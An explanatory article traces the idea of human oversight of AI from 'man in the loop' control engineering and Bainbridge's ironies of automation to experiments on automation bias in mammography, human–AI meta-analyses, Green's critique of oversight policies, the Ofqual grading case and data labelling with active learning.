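# How Human Oversight of AI Spread from Single Decisions to the Whole Lifecycle

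## What did "human in the loop" first mean?

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in the working of an automated system. In the older, narrower sense, the person must act before each output takes effect. For example, a doctor confirms a diagnosis that software has suggested, or an officer authorises a strike on a target that a sensor has picked out. Engineers and companies now often apply the phrase to anyone whose input shapes a system, including people who label the examples it learns from and people who test it before release. Whether people in this wider sense have more control than the person in the narrower sense is disputed.

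In the narrow sense, a human in the loop must act at every decision point, the moment when an output is about to take effect and a person can still accept, change or stop it. A human on the loop watches a running system and can step in, but the system does not wait for approval. The AI lifecycle runs from purpose and design through data preparation, training, testing, deployment and monitoring to retirement. Runtime is the period when the system is in use.

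Human involvement is the broadest term, and means any part people play in building or running a system, whether or not they can stop it. Human oversight means monitoring a system to reduce risk, with the ability to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation must give someone the job and train them for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a reviewer who looks at every output and catches nothing would rate poorly.

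### One tool and the people around it

Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that checks CT scans of the head (cross-sectional X-ray images) for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist or emergency clinician, working under time pressure, reviews the flags, interprets the images and decides on treatment. The risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment. A senior radiologist also audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for model drift, a fall in performance after release because the data or the setting has changed.

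The tool in this example is already in the hospital, but people also take part in developing it and eventually retiring it. In the table below, the deployment and monitoring rows follow Gaube and colleagues, and the other rows list what such a tool would typically need.

| Stage | What happens | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | A developer settles what the tool should flag and what a flag should trigger | Designers, radiologists, emergency doctors |
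| Data preparation | Specialists mark which past scans show bleeding | Radiologists, data engineers |
| Training | A model learns to link scans with those marks | Machine learning engineers |
| Testing | Testers compare its output with expert readings of scans it has not met | Testers, clinical researchers |
| Deployment | The tool flags a scan and a clinician makes the diagnosis | Radiologist or emergency clinician |
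| Monitoring | Staff audit diagnoses and look for drift | Senior radiologist, clinical safety officer |
| Retirement | The hospital withdraws or replaces the tool | Hospital managers, safety officer, developer |

Only the clinician in the deployment row is a human in the loop in the narrow sense. Gaube and colleagues class that clinician as a user doing the task, and assign oversight to the senior radiologist and the safety officer, one layer above. Yet their own example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report for one patient. Using a tool and overseeing it are hard to separate, and someone at a decision point may well be doing both.

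### The person as part of a control loop

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. A control loop repeats four steps: sense the current state, decide what to change, act, and feed the result back so that the next round starts from the new state. A thermostat runs such a loop without a person. It reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and reads again. A driver keeping a car in its lane runs the same kind of loop with eyes, judgement and hands. The driver is part of that loop, so without one the car leaves the road.

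Engineers started to describe people in these terms during the Second World War. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history that stops around 1985, credits Tustin in Britain in 1944 and James, Nichols and Phillips in the United States in 1947 with the first published models. These described the person controlling a tank or an aircraft with the same kinds of equations that engineers used for machines. The ideal operator in this tradition did very little. Birmingham and Taylor (1954), in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, argued that a system works best when the machinery does enough that the human need act only as "a simple amplifier". They based this on evidence that people respond more precisely and less variably when the task is simple.

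Simulation gave people a second role in the loop, as stand-ins for future operators. The historical paper *Simulating Systems Expertise* describes experiments at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, between 1952 and 1954, in which psychologists and programmers simulated an enemy attack to see how the crew of an Air Force radar station would behave. Geisler (1959), in *The Use of Man-Machine Simulation in the Design of Control Systems*, recommended simulations that combined people and machines to help designers specify systems long before anyone would use them. People were therefore already taking part in design and testing in the 1950s, but they had no say over whether the system went into service.

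The wording settled gradually. Bennett (1957), in *Some experimentation on the tie-in of the human operator*, wrote of connecting an operator "to the control loop" of an airborne navigation computer. The phrase had appeared in its older form by December 1965, though earlier uses may well exist. Sullivan (1965), in *Hybrid Simulation of the Apollo Guidance and Navigation System*, described a full-size mockup of the Apollo command module's interior, fitted with the guidance controls and displays, that allowed "man-in-the-loop operation". The laboratory could test the guidance hardware alone, but such tests were limited without a spacecraft and crew to close the loop. With the mockup, engineers could check the equipment and train astronauts on it. By 1973 the phrase was common enough for Gilbert (1973), in *Apollo Experience Report*, to list it as a keyword.

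The fullest early treatment is a NASA contractor's volume with the subtitle "Man in the Loop". Its author, Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, took the idea of a human component literally enough to give its formula. For a person who sees an error on a display and tries to cancel it, the approximate relation is:

Y = K · e^(−jωτ) · (T_L·jω + 1) / [(T_N·jω + 1) · (T_I·jω + 1)]

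Here Y is the person's response relative to the error, ω is how fast the error fluctuates, and j is the square root of −1, conventionally used to keep track of timing. K is how strongly the person reacts. The delay τ is the reaction time, normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and T_N is the lag of nerves and muscles, which engineers commonly set at 0.1 seconds. T_L is how far the person anticipates the error, and T_I is how far they smooth it out. People adjust T_L and T_I without conscious effort until the loop is stable. A noise term called the "remnant" accounts for whatever the formula leaves out. Smith warned that the adjustment could take 15 to 30 seconds, which might be catastrophic in an emergency.

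Nothing in this formula concerns permission or responsibility, but Smith did describe a change in the pilot's job. In early aircraft the pilot kept the machine stable. Once autopilots did that, Smith wrote, the role moved "from that of a stabilizing element to that of a systems manager". By convention a pilot who is aboard has command, which Smith said requires enough information to exercise judgement and the means to interrupt or alter any automatic function. A pilot who may have to take over a loop must also be actively monitoring it. These conditions, from a manual on flight control, would serve quite well as a description of human oversight today.

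### Levels and functions of automation

Computers carried the change further. Sheridan describes how operators first worked on the task by hand, then through displays and controls, and finally how one person supervised several machines from a distance, which is called supervisory control. The supervisor sets goals and constraints, the machine carries out the task using its own sensors, and the supervisor watches, diagnoses failures and takes over when necessary. Sheridan compares this to the relationship between a manager and a subordinate.

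Remote-controlled vehicles for undersea work were an early setting, and they gave rise to a scale that people still use. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not. Three of the levels give the idea:

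- At level 1 the person does everything, without help from the computer.
- At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the person approves.
- At level 6 the computer chooses an action, informs the person, and goes ahead unless the person objects in time.

The blog post *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* matches level 5 with "in the loop" and level 6 with "on the loop". The match is close but not exact, because at level 6 the computer gives notice before it acts, whereas someone on the loop may see an action only as it happens. The two levels differ when the person does nothing, because the action then goes ahead only at level 6. This matters a good deal if the person is tired or busy with something else.

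A single scale doesn't describe the CT tool well, because the tool does much of the analysis and none of the treatment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. For the CT tool, the scanner and hospital software acquire the image, the tool analyses it, the clinician decides, and the clinical team acts. If the hospital later lets the tool reorder the queue of waiting scans by itself, it also automates a decision, even though a doctor still makes every diagnosis.

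Both schemes describe who does what each time a running system handles a case, although designers can also use them before building anything. Parasuraman and colleagues offered theirs as a basis for deciding what to automate. Neither scheme covers the radiologists who labelled the training scans or the manager who can take the tool out of service. A hospital could keep its CT tool at level 5 for every patient without knowing whether anyone had tested it on scans from machines like its own.

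### Bainbridge's ironies

Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human work instead of simply replacing it. The classic account of this change is the psychologist Bainbridge's earlier paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which examined the work left to the operator of an automated plant and found that people are badly placed to do it.

She starts with designers, who may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers make errors too, which become a major source of trouble in operation. They also leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little thought about how to support the person who does them. Broadly, the operator has to monitor whether the automatic system is working and, if it is not, call someone more experienced or take over.

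Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, in few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people best recall what they use often, and they learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An operator taking over also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Because a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong,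 it also requires more skill than average, which the operator may no longer have.

Bainbridge used vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the source, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

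The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, no one can check its decisions in real time. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable, and if the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor basis for evaluating the computer's decisions. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

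Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants, and not all of it applies to every reviewer of AI output. She noted that people do notice abnormal changes in the variables they look at as part of their own control work. A radiologist who reads each scan before looking at the flag is still practising the skill, while one who only confirms flags is more like the control-room operator. How often reviewers catch errors is a question for experiments.

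Bainbridge was writing about the person at the controls, but almost all of her remedies apply before that person faces a decision, and they are work for designers, trainers and whoever approves construction. She suggested some hands-on work in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of hiding a fault by compensating for it. Where a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If no one could provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

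### Three lineages in one phrase

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, identify three meanings of "human in the loop" that have merged in today's phrase. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm, and in autonomous weapons, the human must authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's interactions are used to train the model further. Mitchell and colleagues find that all three roles fall on the same user when the system is an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one.

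Their definition of human in the loop is accordingly wide, covering people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. *Human In The Loop*, an explainer from the engineers' professional body IEEE, also includes the annotators and reviewers who help train and evaluate a model.

Mitchell and colleagues give this history only a sentence or so, in a paper that argues for better support for overseers. Their aviation label is loose, since one of the works they cite for it, Bainbridge's, is mainly about process plants and takes only some examples from the flight deck. The three uses they list also leave out the operator of the 1950s and 1960s, who was treated as a component of the loop with a gain and a delay. Still, their account explains a real confusion. When one phrase covers pilots, officers and data labelers, it is easy to credit the labelers with powers that only the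 other two have. A pilot can take the controls and an officer can withhold a strike, but a person who labels data can do neither and may never learn what the system did with the labels.

"More oversight" is similarly ambiguous because oversight can widen in three ways. First, it can cover more stages of the lifecycle. In the CT example, radiologists might review the labels before training and the test results before purchase, as well as the flagged scans. Second, it can involve more kinds of people, such as the safety officer, a developer or a compliance officer. Third, it can extend from single outputs to whole systems and the organisations around them. Gaube and colleagues describe much of this third change as layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects or halts one output, such as the report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks at performance over many cases and can lead to retraining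 the model or rearranging the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for example when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

These directions often go together, but they don't have to. A hospital that has an emergency doctor countersign every radiologist's reading adds another kind of person, but still checks one output at a time, at the same stage. A senior radiologist who moves from checking individual scans to studying a month of missed bleeds changes what the hospital oversees without adding anyone. A developer who pays radiologists to label scans involves people at an earlier stage, but this extends oversight only if those radiologists can act on problems they find.

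## How reliably do people catch errors when they review single decisions?

Bainbridge reasoned that an operator cannot properly check a machine that does the job better than the operator does. Researchers have since tested a similar idea with AI systems that give a prediction or a recommendation. They show reviewers a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and count how often the reviewers accept the incorrect ones. In several experiments, doctors did so in at least a third of cases. The results vary a lot with the reviewer's experience, the kind of error and the way the system presents its advice.

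The usual explanation for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, known from older research on aviation and monitoring. People overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they act on incorrect advice.

### Experiments in breast screening

Much of the recent evidence comes from mammography, where researchers can establish independently which women had cancer. In July 2026 a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published an eye-tracking experiment in *Radiology*. According to AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided, then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool missed 14 cancers among the 60 cases analyzed. For these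 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Each reader saw the same cases both ways, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the fall.

False alarms did less damage. Surprisingly, readers did better with the tool on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39%, compared with 21% unaided. The marks came with scores, and the highest in one published example was only 35 out of 100, so readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. A mark also shows a reviewer where to look, which makes a false alarm easier to check than a miss.

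The eye-tracking data explain only part of the fall of 32 percentage points. Readers fixated on the missed cancers only slightly less often with the tool (0.44 times a second) than without it (0.47). A conference abstract of the work, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports shorter fixations on false alarms, where readers did better.

In a 2026 study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested whether it helps radiologists to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Six radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. When the radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed the altered version in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after making their own reading,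 they moved to the wrong answer in 33.9%.

Pesapane's team calls this second error anchoring. The word usually means giving too much weight to what one sees first, but these readers gave up a correct first impression. The team suggests that a safer workflow may need an initial unaided reading, but such a reading gave little protection in its own data.

Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI helped more, cutting both rates by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%. Readers saw the heatmaps in the last of three phases, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

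The best-known experiment of this kind is older. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
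|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures look worse than the newer ones but are harder to interpret. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with unaided reading, so part of the gap may be due to harder mammograms. The researchers also made up the suggestions and told readers they came from a new AI product, so the results concern trust in a supposed AI and do not become outdated as the technology improves.

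Experience helps in other tasks too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3%. The very experienced readers did not change their ratings. But there were only 30 readings per group and condition. Pesapane's most experienced readers also still followed about 30% of the altered recommendations that they saw first.

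Reviewers can also judge a case correctly and still act on the AI's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, scored the BI-RADS category and the plan for the patient separately. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainee had chosen the correct category, the trainee changed the plan to match the AI in 19.4% of cases, which a hospital would miss if it audited only the categories.

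None of these percentages is an error rate for ordinary clinics. Two-thirds of the Nottingham cases were cancers, and Pesapane's team made the AI wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Frequent errors might have made readers more suspicious than they would be in a clinic, where errors are rarer. But readers might also have been less careful in the experiments because no patient depended on their answers.

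### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs more than skill. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Most of the mammography experiments gave readers the means to intervene and tested whether they knew enough to recognise a problem.

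Time affects several of these conditions. Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses and focus on borderline grades. The workshops did not measure how many errors each approach caught, but they suggest that requiring people to check everything can lead to poor checking. In the Nottingham experiment, readers took a median of 34 seconds on a case with four or more marks and 25 seconds on one with none, so a tool meant to help can add to the workload.

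A reviewer's authority to override a system is harder to study in a laboratory. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists this authority among the things that organisations wrongly take for granted. A reviewer may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right. The paper's example of deference is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to estimate a suspect's risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this "a classic case of automation bias", but its evidence doesn't establish that. Officers may have deferred to the tool, or it may often have been right, and distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how officers acted when it was wrong.

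### When the combination does better

An organisation that adds a reviewer usually hopes that the two together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, had done the same for mostly older kinds of AI. They measured effects with Hedges' g:

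g = J · (M_combination − M_baseline) / SD

M is average performance, SD is the standard deviation, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the combination scored half a standard deviation higher than the baseline.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 74 papers | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Combination against the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
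| Combination against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second comparison in the 2026 analysis uses only the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers and extracted data for that analysis, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step. The better performer is also a slightly harsh baseline, because some of its lead in an experiment may be due to luck.

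In one set of experiments described in the 2024 paper, people saw an AI's prediction and then made the final decision. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The difference between the combined accuracy and the AI's accuracy is the share of cases in which people corrected a wrong output minus the share in which they spoiled a right one. With the hotel reviews, people therefore spoiled more answers than they corrected, which lowered accuracy by four percentage points. With the birds, they raised accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred cases, or 63%.

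The wider data in the 2024 analysis follow the same pattern. Humans and AI working together did better than either alone when the human was better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits Bainbridge's argument fairly well, and it poses a difficulty for people who want human review because a system is powerful.

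The 2024 analysis measured the loss relative to the AI working alone, so Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) can't infer from it, as they do in *Humanwashing*, that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. With the hotel reviews, people working with AI were still 14 points more accurate than people without it. Wilson and Swana's main complaint is more convincing. It concerns "humanwashing", their term for mentioning a human in the loop to reassure the public without evidence that the human has any effect.

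Review can also be worth having even when it lowers average accuracy. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and outperforming both the human and the AI alone. The meta-analyses test the third standard. A reviewer who introduces several harmless errors but stops a fatal one may do more good than harm, and average accuracy would not show this.

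Some conditions seem to favour review. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both are correlations across very different experiments, and the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect from explanations or from displaying the AI's confidence. In radiology, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women and detected cancer more accurately with AI support. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes another study, published in *Radiology* one week after the Nottingham paper, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. The findings are compatible, because a tool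 can improve the overall result while making its users worse on the cases it gets wrong.

### Overseeing a discriminatory recommendation

Unlike a missed cancer, which eventually comes to light, discrimination may go unnoticed because each decision can look reasonable on its own. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct it. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models on the results to predict who would perform well. A "generic" model could use gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model did not receive those two facts.

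The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked without AI, some saw the fair model's recommendations, and some saw the generic model's. The participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Those with the generic model knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical, and they followed both models about equally. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model did not reduce the nationality bias.

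Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. People gave the advice little weight, but enough to change whom they discriminated against. A reviewer who often overrides a system can still fail as a safeguard if the overrides don't target its errors.

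In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Without that guidance and feedback, reviewers have little basis for using their authority to reject a recommendation.

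### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Governments had meanwhile written human review into many of their rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials be free to depart from its output, and some require "meaningful" human input.

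Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Second, if review doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty algorithm look safe without fixing it. Agencies adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output. Workload makes the official's position worse. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

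Green proposes putting the main burden on the institution, in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show empirical evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. The public must then be able to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency adopts the tool. Agencies can currently just assert that an official will check the output, but under this proposal they would first have to run something like the Joint Research Centre's experiment with their own staff and tool.

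The newer evidence partly supports the first flaw Green identifies. Reviewers miss many errors, but they also catch some, and on average people with AI outperform people without it. An agency that relies on unaided officials could therefore make better decisions on average by giving them a decent tool, even if they check it badly. The second flaw remains, because the policies present the reviewer as protection against the tool's errors, and better decisions on average do little to help a person whose case the tool got wrong.

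A more practical worry is that the institutions that approve projects are also made up of people, who may be short of time or expertise, or may want the project to go ahead. An episode in England showed that an agency's early review can be as much a formality as an official's signature.

### A fault no reviewer could correct

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm to standardise teachers' proposed grades, drawing on each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered disproportionately. A capable student could receive a lower grade because earlier students at the same school had done poorly.

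An official who checked each grade before release could have confirmed that the school's history was correct and that the software had applied the formula properly, and would then have approved the grade. The fault was in the formula and in the decision to give a school's record so much weight. It showed up as a pattern across schools, which nobody can see in one student's file, and only someone with authority over the method could have prevented it.

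People were involved at that earlier stage. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Days after the A-level results came out, the government gave in to protests and let students use their teachers' grades if those were higher.

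The Ofqual case supports earlier oversight, provided that the overseers have power. The experiments on reviewers support it less directly. They show that an organisation shouldn't rely on review at the decision point, but they don't show that people do better at an earlier stage. Evidence for that has to come from what happens when developers change something earlier in the process.

In breast screening with double reading, two people normally assess each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI with a human as the first reader. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from the AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% with a human first reader, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold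 the researchers had chosen in advance.

An AI system's threshold for flagging cases also determines which ones reviewers see. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examines a workflow in which eye specialists never see the images the AI has cleared, so they cannot catch disease it has missed. A more cautious threshold recovered some of the missed cases of diabetic eye disease with little extra work. For age-related macular degeneration, it recovered few missed cases and added far more images to review. The researchers propose that specialists also review borderline images among those the AI has cleared.

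The Joint Research Centre's experiment also supports adding oversight at other stages rather than moving it there. Removing gender from the model's inputs ended the gender bias in the professionals' choices, which they had failed to correct themselves. But they still favoured Germans when the model had no information about nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore want organisations to monitor the overrides as well as the AI. The EDPS considers oversight at runtime potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. A caseworker might know about a mistake in one applicant's income record that a designer couldn't have known about.

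If a system's errors have serious consequences, and reviewers cannot recognise them and developers cannot remove them, the remaining choice is not to use the system. Bainbridge concluded much the same about plants that nobody could make safe. Green's first stage allows for that choice, while a rule that only requires a human reviewer leaves out the question of whether to use the system. Ofqual was probably close to this position. The students had not sat the exams, and neither a better formula nor a more careful reviewer could have established what grades they would have earned.

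## How did people become part of data preparation?

The fault in Ofqual's algorithm lay in a formula that people had written. In a system that learns from examples, people don't write the rule but label past cases with the answer they consider right, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The people who define the labels and those who apply them therefore shape decisions about future cases.

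The definitions people choose when labeling data can cause errors later. Chilamkurthy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built software that finds bleeds on head CT scans, described in *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings*. They counted old bleeds as positive along with fresh ones, and they attributed some of the software's errors to this choice, because it occasionally mistook stroke damage or enlarged fluid spaces for a bleed. A clinician reviewing the scan could dismiss such a flag but could not change the definition behind it.

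Cost was one reason for moving to labels. Lewis and Gale (1994) wrote in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* that labelling examples takes less skill and expense than building classification rules by hand. Recognising a news story about savings bonds is easier than writing rules that distinguish it from every other story.

### Labelling by crowd

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, required this work on a new scale. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words, and search engines supplied candidate pictures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, read a category's definition and marked the pictures that fitted it.

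Several workers voted on each picture, and "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat". The team first collected at least ten votes on each picture in a sample to learn how reliable a given level of consensus was. It then gathered votes on the remaining pictures until each reached a set level of confidence.

The ImageNet team used a crowd because it had too many images for a small group of annotators. An earlier competition had 19,737 images in 20 categories, while ImageNet's first competition, in 2010, had about 1.5 million images in 1,000 categories. The crowd only voted, while the researchers chose the categories. In 2012, they replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions.

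By 2015 researchers were using the phrase "humans in the loop" for data preparation. For *LSUN*, Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) started with up to 100 million candidate pictures per category. In each round, workers labelled a random sample and a model learned from their labels. The software accepted pictures the model scored high, discarded those it scored low and passed the unclear ones to the next round. The loop here was a cycle of labelling and training, in which workers helped prepare data rather than check an output before it took effect.

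Yu and colleagues controlled the workers closely. Each batch of 205 pictures contained 55 with known answers. Workers had to correct any mistakes on the first 15 before continuing, and could not submit the batch until they got at least 90% of another 20 right. The researchers also wrote the instructions and decided, for example, that a single visible wheel was not enough to count as a bicycle. They acknowledged that such decisions were "ultimately subjective".

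### Choosing which cases a person labels

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by using the current model to pick which examples to label next. Lewis and Gale called their version uncertainty sampling. A model trained on a few examples scores all the unlabelled ones, a person labels the ones with the least certain predictions, and the model trains again on the enlarged set. They tested this on 319,463 news headlines, using topics so rare that a random sample might contain no examples of them. Uncertainty sampling needed up to 500 times fewer labels to reach the same performance. The computer took the labels from the news agency's keywords, so no person labelled anything during the test.

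A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a model gives a scan a probability p of showing a bleed, its entropy in bits is:

H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. Suppose the CT tool's developer has three unlabelled scans, scored 0.97, 0.55 and 0.10. Their entropies are about 0.19, 0.99 and 0.47 bits. If a radiologist has time to label only one, the developer should send the scan scored 0.55. The model leans only slightly towards a bleed on that scan, so either label would teach it something, while a label on the scan scored 0.97 would probably just confirm the model's prediction. With only two possible answers, other common measures of uncertainty rank the same scan first, as *Ocean Data Quality Assessment through Outlier Detection-enhanced Active Learning* (2023) notes.

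The weakness of the method is the scan scored 0.10. If it does show a bleed, the model is fairly confidently wrong, and the radiologist may never see it. Lewis and Gale knew that a single model tends to underestimate its own uncertainty. One remedy is to train several models and look for scans on which they disagree. Kuo, Häne and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Active Learning for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, did this with four models, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

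JS = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If two models both score a scan 0.5, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If one scores it 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29, so the result is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The measure therefore ranks scans on which models confidently disagree above scans on which every model is uncertain.

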